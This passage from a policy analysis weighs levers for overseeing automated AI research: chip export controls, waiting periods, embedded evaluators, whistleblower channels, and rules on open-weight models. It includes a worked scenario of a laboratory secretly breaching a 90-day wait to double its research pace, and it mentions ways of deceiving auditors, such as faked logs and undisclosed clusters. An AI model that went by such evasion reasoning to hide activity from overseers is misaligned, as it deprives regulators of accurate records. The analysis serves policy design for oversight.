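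| Limits on distillation | Fair: providers can spot suspicious traffic | Fair: records suggest who asked, not how they used the answers | Poor: copiers can switch to a new model within a day | Poor: most of the accused companies are in China |
| Export-control orders on models | Fair: a shutdown is obvious, one foreign user is not | Good: the letter names a company | Good: Anthropic cut off access within hours | Fair: they work on hosted models, not downloaded ones |
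| Talent controls | Fair: new jobs become public, conversations don't | Fair: employers know who left, not what they passed on | Fair: paid leave works at once, but lawsuits take months | Poor: California voids non-competes, and other limits stop at the border |
| Publication review | Good: a forbidden paper is there for all to read | Good: authors sign their work | Poor: nobody can recall a posted paper | Poor: the First Amendment protects Americans, and foreigners can ignore it |

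One serious weakness can defeat a lever, so adding up the ratings would be misleading. Publication review has two good ratings, but even a reviewer who can see exactly who broke the rule can't undo what rivals have learned from the paper. Approval applies early enough to matter, but a regulator without access to the laboratory may never learn of a breach.

Breaches of rules aimed at leading developers are relatively easy to attribute because there are so few of these developers. An inspector who finds a new model in the training code at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't have to work out who put it there. Chip investigators often have to trace the buyer through brokers, shell companies and warehouses in several countries. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) had to combine Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify the likely routes. Some non-chip levers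 could therefore work better than chip controls against domestic breaches, provided that someone can inspect what the company does internally.

The table leaves out political will. In January 2026 the government loosened its policy on selling certain chips to China (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). When BIS (2026) announced the November rule on rentals, it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A department reluctant to enforce chip rules could be just as reluctant to enforce rules on research agents, and far fewer outsiders would notice.

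### A laboratory that secretly doubles its pace

Suppose a law requires a 90-day wait before a new model may do AI research. A laboratory in California puts its new model to work on the first day, tells nobody outside and doubles its rate of progress. The progress it makes before anyone stops it is

progress = delay × speed-up

The table shows the longest delay for several ways of finding out or acting, and how much ordinary progress the laboratory would make in that time at double speed.

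| What ends the delay | Longest delay | Ordinary progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| An embedded evaluator's weekly check of the logs | 7 days | 2 weeks |
| An updated safety case under the 14-day rule IAPS proposes | 14 days | 4 weeks |
| A quarterly report | 3 months | 6 months |
| A yearly audit | 12 months | 2 years |
| A new law with an 18-month lead-in | 18 months | 3 years |
| A government decision as slow as the Megaspeed listing | 18 months | 3 years |

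Half of this progress would have happened anyway at the old pace. But the calculation assumes that the pace stays at double. If it rose steadily from two to four times the old pace over 18 months, the laboratory would make four and a half years' worth of progress instead of three.

Chip inspectors would notice nothing, because the laboratory bought no chips. There would be no injured outsider to sue and no paper to review. The engineers who review the new model's code would notice first, perhaps on the same day. An embedded evaluator might find out within a week. The regulator might not learn of the breach until the next quarterly report, and then only if the company reported it truthfully. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop, warns that a great deal of acceleration could happen secretly in this way, with few visible effects until the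 resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

After an engineer's tip, the research would continue until the regulator had enough evidence to order a halt. Suppose she reports the breach after ten days, an evaluator with access to the logs takes two weeks to confirm it, and the regulator takes another week to order a halt. The research runs for 31 days, and the laboratory makes 62 days' worth of ordinary progress. If no evaluator has access, the regulator has to obtain and interpret the records itself. If that takes 180 days, the research runs for 197 days and the laboratory makes about 13 months' worth of ordinary progress.

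If nobody has the power to order a halt, a company can continue the research for as long as it likes. This is roughly the situation in California today. The state has no waiting period in force, and if a company broke one it had promised in its framework, the state could fine it at most $1 million per violation.

### Which levers need each other

Someone has to check companies' reports. The Carnegie Endowment describes California's SB 53 as a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

 

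ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) replies that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is right about the law as it stands. The Carnegie Endowment itself says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement.

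Evaluators in turn need information from insiders. Prosecutors allege that a warehouse full of replica servers was meant to deceive auditors who could inspect the hardware in person, and a laboratory could fake a log entry far more easily than a server. Evaluators can compare logs with electricity use and computing bills, but an engineer can tell them that the company moved an experiment to a cluster they didn't know about. Insiders need legal protection before they will report this, and they need an official with the power to act on it.

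An approval requirement works only if the penalty for ignoring it outweighs the benefit of a head start, and imposing that penalty requires records that prove the breach. A waiting period requires enough security to keep rivals from stealing the model while it sits unused.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball concedes that oversight of automated research now depends mainly on trust in the laboratories, yet he opposes imposing standards because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones. His doubt is reasonable for a limit on capability growth, which nobody can measure well, but less convincing for access logs and protected reporting channels, which would be useful under almost any later rule.

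### Which levers work against each other

Secrecy and transparency conflict most directly, because companies keep secret the methods that regulators most want to know about. Compulsory reports can also crowd out voluntary ones. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants who had worked in government praised the companies' willingness to share information informally. They feared that a strict legal duty would give company lawyers more say over what officials hear. A regulator could keep the required report short and preserve informal briefings alongside it, though a company can end those briefings at any time.

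Liability may have a similar effect. The nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on OpenAI's own technical report. Other companies could conclude that a frank account of an accident mainly helps people who sue them. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using mandatory safety reports as evidence, but that would weaken lawsuits that are already hard to win.

Security conflicts with whistleblowing because the monitoring that catches spies also catches engineers who write to a regulator. The remedy is a reporting channel that the company can't monitor, run by officials who are allowed to receive the company's secrets.

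### Foreign developers

An American regulator could take almost none of these steps if the laboratory in the example were in Hangzhou. It could not place an evaluator there, protect an engineer who spoke up or order the research to stop. Toner and colleagues think the EU AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU either.

One proposal is for the United States and its allies to consider gathering intelligence on automated research at foreign companies, and IFP recommends better intelligence on foreign AI development. If spies discovered that a company had doubled its pace, their governments would still need a way to respond, such as negotiating, imposing sanctions or tightening the supply of chips.

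Chip controls are the strongest of these responses because the legal duty stays with the chip after its sale. Under the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia that later decides to rent its chips to Chinese companies above the limit needs an American licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Enforcement still depends on detecting violations. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to a Senate committee, Huang described new Nvidia software that helps detect smuggling, but said no company could stop it alone. China can also reduce its exposure by making more of its own chips.

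### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, waiting periods, export-control orders and bans on distillation no longer have any hold on the copies.

Governments can still influence where people run the model at scale. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The United States could restrict what its cloud companies host, but that would affect ordinary customers more than a laboratory with its own servers.

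The supply of chips limits how many copies of a model a laboratory can run. Holding a trillion-parameter model in memory at two bytes per parameter takes at least 25 H100s. The 760 or so H100s that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence could run at most 30 copies. Each copy can serve many agents at once, so 30 copies are enough for a serious research project, though far fewer than a frontier developer can run.

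Automation could also make open models less important at the frontier. Toner and colleagues expect that if gains from automated research compound, leading companies' internal models may pull further ahead of anything the public can download. Rules written on the assumption that open models are always a few months behind would then fail to cover the most capable systems.

### Substitutes for chip controls or supplements to them

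The case for using other levers instead of chip controls is strongest for the leading American developers, because export controls never limited how those companies use chips in their own data centres.

Critics add that chip controls may become less effective over time. Rhodium Group describes the view of Huang and others that tighter rules push China to make its own chips and deprive the United States of a source of influence. If they are right, governments will eventually need other levers.

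People who see the other levers as supplements to chip controls argue that automation makes chips more valuable. Once agents do the research, a company with more chips can run more agents, so Toner and colleagues expect computing power to become a larger advantage. Rhodium Group summarises another argument, made by Anthropic and others, that the United States can safely pace its own developers only if something slows China's at the same time.

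Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, would raise America's lead in computing power over China from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If American capacity stayed the same, this would halve China's. As a rough comparison, by the earlier calculations, halving research compute slows software progress by between 27% and nearly half, while a 90-day waiting period slows it by about 13%.

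These figures assume that Chinese laboratories would lose research capacity in proportion to everything else, but they might instead protect research and serve fewer customers. The effect may also fade. Rhodium Group expects a 5- to 17-fold American lead by 2030 under strict enforcement, depending on how quickly China expands its own production.

For foreign rivals, the evidence suggests that other levers only supplement chip controls, since security and limits on distillation can deny them a leader's work but can't restrain their own research. Rules on internal use would restrain the leading companies at home, which export controls were never designed to do. The cap on research compute in California's SB 27 would combine the two approaches by metering the chips a company already owns, which are much easier to count than its ideas.
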